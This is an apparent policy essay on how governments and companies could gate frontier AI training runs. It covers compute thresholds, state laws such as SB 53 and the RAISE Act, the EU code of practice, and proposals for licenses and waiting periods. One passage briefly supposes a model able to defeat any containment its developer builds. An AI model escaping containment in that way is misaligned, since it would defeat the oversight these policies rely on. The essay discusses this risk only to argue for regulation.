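The United States briefly had a broader rule. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report "ongoing or planned activities related to training" models with more than 10^26 FLOP. They also had to report their safety test results and how they protected the training process and the weights. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP. Owners also had to report clusters with a peak rate of 10^20 operations a second, the same as the example cluster. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports covering activities planned for the next six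 months.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes the order as the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier development. President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, before the Commerce Department finished its rule. In June 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government before release. The process gives officials access to models that are already finished.

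Advance notice has some value even if the government can't block a run. An agency that hears about a run six months ahead can ask about containment, arrange for testers and later compare the run with the plan. If an agency had had the original schedules on file, outsiders could have asked it whether the holds of 2026 were real.

An American agency that objected to a plan would have little legal authority to act, however. A commenter on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, points out that no existing statute explicitly mentions frontier training runs, compute allocation or capability caps. The government would have to stretch an emergency law, and the Supreme Court has already refused to read one such law as allowing peacetime tariffs. This is one reader's analysis, but it fits the 2023 order, which used the Defense Production Act only to collect information.

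### Policies that companies must write and follow

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how they review risks when they decide "to deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally." The law does not require this for the decision to start training.

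The law affects training indirectly, because the framework must also describe how the company protects unreleased weights from theft. A company that began pretraining with weaker security than its framework described could be breaking the law. The company could also make a launch gate legally binding by writing it into the framework.

But the company could later remove the gate, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty for ignoring the gate is $1 million per violation, about what the example cluster costs to run for five hours.

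Enforcement also gives companies a reason to promise less in the document that regulators read. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He regards the first as written for the law and the second as "for real," and doubts anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game.

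SB 53's reporting rules have gaps during training too. Large developers must send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer may not have to report the theft of a half-trained model.

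New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm," but even that version left the decision to start training to developers. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. Developers will have to publish a framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's financial regulator. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 is also similar to California's law.

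California came much closer to a launch gate in 2024 with SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer would have had to protect the model against theft, be able to promptly shut down both the model and its training, write a safety protocol, and make senior staff responsible for carrying it out. The state's attorney general would have received a copy of the protocol.

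Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. His point is fair, and the earlier comparison of triggers shows how much a compute threshold misses, but this supports adding other triggers more than it supports having none.

SB 1047 would still have let the developer judge its own readiness, with the state able to sue afterward. But its fines were better matched to the size of the run. For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could have fined the developer up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, or about $43 million for the example run.

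On paper, the strictest current text on training is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to evaluate their models at set points throughout development, and may define those points by training compute. They also promise to "only proceed with the development" of a model if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

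That rule covers hold points, and a regulator can ask a company to show that it followed it. But the company sets the criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether the model meets them. Signing is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused.

### Powers to halt

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion, more than three times the cost of the example run.

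These powers apply to the European market, so the Commission can keep a model from European customers but can't order a company to stop a training run in Texas. They may still affect whether a run starts, since a company has less reason to train a model it expects to have trouble selling in Europe.

American proposals have moved from release toward training over the past year. OpenAI and Anthropic both published plans in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a policy think tank, notes that OpenAI's proposed evaluator could not block a deployment, whereas Anthropic wanted testing like the Federal Aviation Administration's, with the government able to block or reverse deployments that failed testing. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies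 and a power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

Amodei's essay of November 30 brings the start of training under the same power. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles for companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess risks when they start training a new frontier model, when they begin to use it internally and when they release it. They would have to disclose serious incidents.
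- Government agencies, or third parties with a government license, would test and audit models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could block its release, its internal use or its training, under clear procedures.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access close to an employee's.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. An agency could extend the wait.
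- Authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a set level of ability without matching safety and security.

According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei considered a different form of the last principle, which would cap the compute that companies use to make models more capable. He prefers the link between abilities and safeguards, with an agency setting the thresholds. That approach avoids penalizing a company that has good safeguards, but unlike a compute cap, it requires someone to predict a model's abilities before the model exists.

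On the scale above, this is a power to halt with some features of a license. A company would assess the risk and could then proceed unless an agency stepped in. For that to work, the agency needs the assessment early enough to read it before launch. If the company could file on a Friday and start on Monday, the agency would have to interrupt an expensive run instead of delaying one that had not begun. A minimum period between filing and launch would solve much of this problem. Lawmakers could go further and bar the run from starting until the agency has answered, which would in effect make the rule a license.

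### The wait as a control rod

Amodei compares the 60-to-90-day wait to a reactor's control rods. Anthropic's own trial lasts only 14 days, though *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he said it could grow over time.

The longer version would noticeably reduce the amount of work done. In the earlier example of a 90-day cycle, a 14-day wait reduced it by less than 3%. A 60-day wait would reduce it by 11%, from the equivalent of 108 days' work to 96. A 90-day wait would reduce it by 17%, to 90 days' work, and no model would help build its immediate successor.

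A waiting period is more like a reactor's delayed neutrons than its control rods. It postpones each model's contribution to the next one without reducing it, just as delayed neutrons slow a rise in power without preventing it. A control rod lowers k, the reactor's multiplication factor, and its closer equivalent here would be the agency's authority to extend the wait or block a run.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, making a similar complaint. He says the waits are "too fast" and that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

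Some theoretical work still supports limiting speed. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a technology that companies learn about both by scaling it up and by letting time pass. It shows that an adaptive cap on the technology's growth rate gives a regulator the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the learning process turns out to be. This favors a wait that an agency can adjust over a fixed one. The result comes from a mathematical model, and a real regulator would also need a reliable measure of how fast AI is growing.

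### Bills that would require permission

The strongest bill before Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026. It would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules for reviewing models.

Accounts differ on what would follow the pause. The Associated Press story *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), published in the Los Angeles Times, describes federal approval before deployment. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes a permit requirement for any work on advanced AI, a threshold that the department's secretary could adjust, and complete access to the companies' digital and physical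 infrastructure. In the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar promise review processes for both "development and deployment," which fits Wilkins's account better.

The penalties resemble those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

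The bill's definition of superintelligence would be hard to apply before a training run starts. It covers a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Including easily modified systems would help against a company that stopped just short of that performance, since a base model might need only some reinforcement learning to reach it. But before pretraining, officials would have only a forecast of the model's loss to judge by. Requiring a license for every run above a fixed size would be cruder but much easier to administer.

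An older Senate bill, S. 2938, introduced in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, does set a fixed compute threshold. Congress Docket, a site that summarizes legislation, reports that the bill defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless Congress approves a different definition from the Secretary of Energy. Developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing program before deploying such a system. The prohibition applies to release, although coverage depends on training compute.

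Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a presidential veto takes up to 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a bill that Trump vetoed would need the votes of about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to become law.

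A licensing law is therefore unlikely before 2029 unless Trump changes his mind. A weaker law is more plausible. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) finds support in both parties for requiring frontier developers to adopt a risk framework covering development and deployment. Ted Cruz, the outgoing Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

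### Agreements without an enforcer

Trump's preferred approach so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed in September 2026 with Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), its measures are largely voluntary, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, though it leaves room for regulation later. Trump calls this "self-policing." The accord ranks below notice on the scale because companies can ignore it without breaking the law.

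Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's essay. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds.

Altman and Brockman do not name a threshold, however. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks perplexity, used with other evaluations, is the most promising basis for one, and that monitorability should be the test for passing the first threshold. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

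It also lacks an enforcer. UA.News notes that OpenAI does not explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI's concession that interpreting the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment." If each developer judges for itself, the company with the loosest interpretation will go first. If developers judge one another, they will be deciding how fast their competitors may move, which could also raise antitrust problems. Having an agency interpret the standards would avoid both problems.

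### Rivals who do not wait

The usual objection to any compulsory gate is that competitors abroad will not wait. Trump has argued for light rules because China might catch up. How much of its lead a country would lose depends on how long the gate delays runs. Suppose American companies are six months ahead, each makes two frontier runs a year, and a three-week review delays each run by the full three weeks. They would lose six weeks a year, and the lead would last a little over four years if nothing else changed.

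The real loss should be smaller, since officials can review a plan while engineers finish the cluster and do precursor runs. A three-week review would cost about $101 million if it left the example cluster idle, but if it overlapped with preparation, the main expense would be staff time.

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei wants to protect the American lead over China by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off remote access from China to data centers. Tighter controls would give American companies more room to be careful. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also suggests starting with domestic regulation, although the group's long-term plan puts an international agreement first. Neither approach works if the lead is already small, and outsiders have no good way to measure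 the lead.

Among companies under the same law, competition is instead an argument for a gate. OpenAI and Anthropic have both cited rivals who may be less careful, and a gate that binds every company removes that excuse.

A company might avoid a launch gate by training abroad. A cluster of 100,000 chips is hard to hide because it draws something like 140 megawatts, but a company doesn't need to hide it if the host country has no objection. The EU's approach partly addresses this, because its rules apply to any company that sells a model in Europe, wherever it did the training. A country with a large market could similarly require evidence from a launch gate as a condition of sale, but it would see that evidence only if the company wanted to sell there. The country could not stop a foreign company from training a model for its own use.

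### Whether officials could judge a run

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that case-by-case regulation is bound to fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. According to Common Dreams, they fear that companies would keep acting dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval."

Their objection is stronger against a license based on predicted behavior than against one based on the condition of the facility, which an inspector can check. Evidence about the facility's condition would have been relevant to most of the incidents of 2026. The agency would have to state plainly that its approval covers the containment and does not certify the model as safe. Inspection would not be enough for a model that might defeat any containment its developer can build, which is the case Westover and Sheffield worry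 about most.

The agency would also need people who understand training clusters, and AI companies pay such people far more than governments do. Evaluators embedded in the companies could supply some of this knowledge. Banking supervision, which Amodei cites as a model, already places officials inside large banks.

Critics also expect the largest companies to capture the regulator and shape the rules to suit themselves. UA.News quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accusing Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. Fixed costs would favor large firms. A $10 million review would add about 2% to the cost of the example run, but 7% to a run of 10^26 FLOP. But a rule that starts at 10^26 FLOP exempts most AI companies, and the state laws reserve their heaviest duties for the richest developers.

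Capture could also make the rules too weak. In October 2026, an industry draft bill that Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted in Congress leaked. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote in a post reprinted by Common Dreams that the draft contained none of the sensible measures in Amodei's essay. It would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. According to UA.News, one of Anthropic's top lobbyists later promised to revise it. Bullock thinks the company should be judged by the bills it supports, and predicts that it will keep opposing strong ones. Amodei has promised to make his five principles one of his top priorities, so the next Congress will offer a fair test.

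The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress abolished it and gave regulation to the separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which began work in 1975. The government is now pushing the NRC to speed up licensing, and the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) warns that this must not damage public confidence in the agency's independent, expert oversight. An AI agency would face more pressure from the start, because the president sees the AI industry as driving the stock market and helping the United States compete with China.

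### A gate that its builder can waive

These objections have to be weighed against the alternative, a gate that a company can remove when it becomes inconvenient. Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI that it would "halt further development" if their technology outran their ability to operate it safely, and Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause scaling or delay deployment. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, which collected these promises, says that none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to keep them. That is unfair to OpenAI, which stopped training in August and September, but it describes Anthropic's February rewrite accurately enough.

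InfoCom reports that Amodei welcomed the White House accord but warned that the public would be endangered if even one company backed away from its voluntary commitments. His company's history supports the warning. A voluntary gate is also least reliable when it matters most, because a developer has the strongest motive to waive it when a rival is close behind and the next model looks valuable.

Even a weak law would limit waivers if it required a company to file its launch conditions with an agency and get the agency's consent before amending them for an approved run. Managers could still write lenient conditions, but they couldn't relax them on their own in the last week before launch. The agency could enforce this rule without special insight into AI, by comparing the conditions on file with the evidence the company had on the day it started the run.

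Amodei also wants federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even when they comply with safety regulations. Liability gives a company a reason to keep its gate working between inspections. But a court can order compensation only after the harm, and a large enough accident would cost more than a company could pay. The United States has accepted this limit in nuclear power, where since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has capped what reactor operators owe after an accident, and the government relies on licensing to prevent one.
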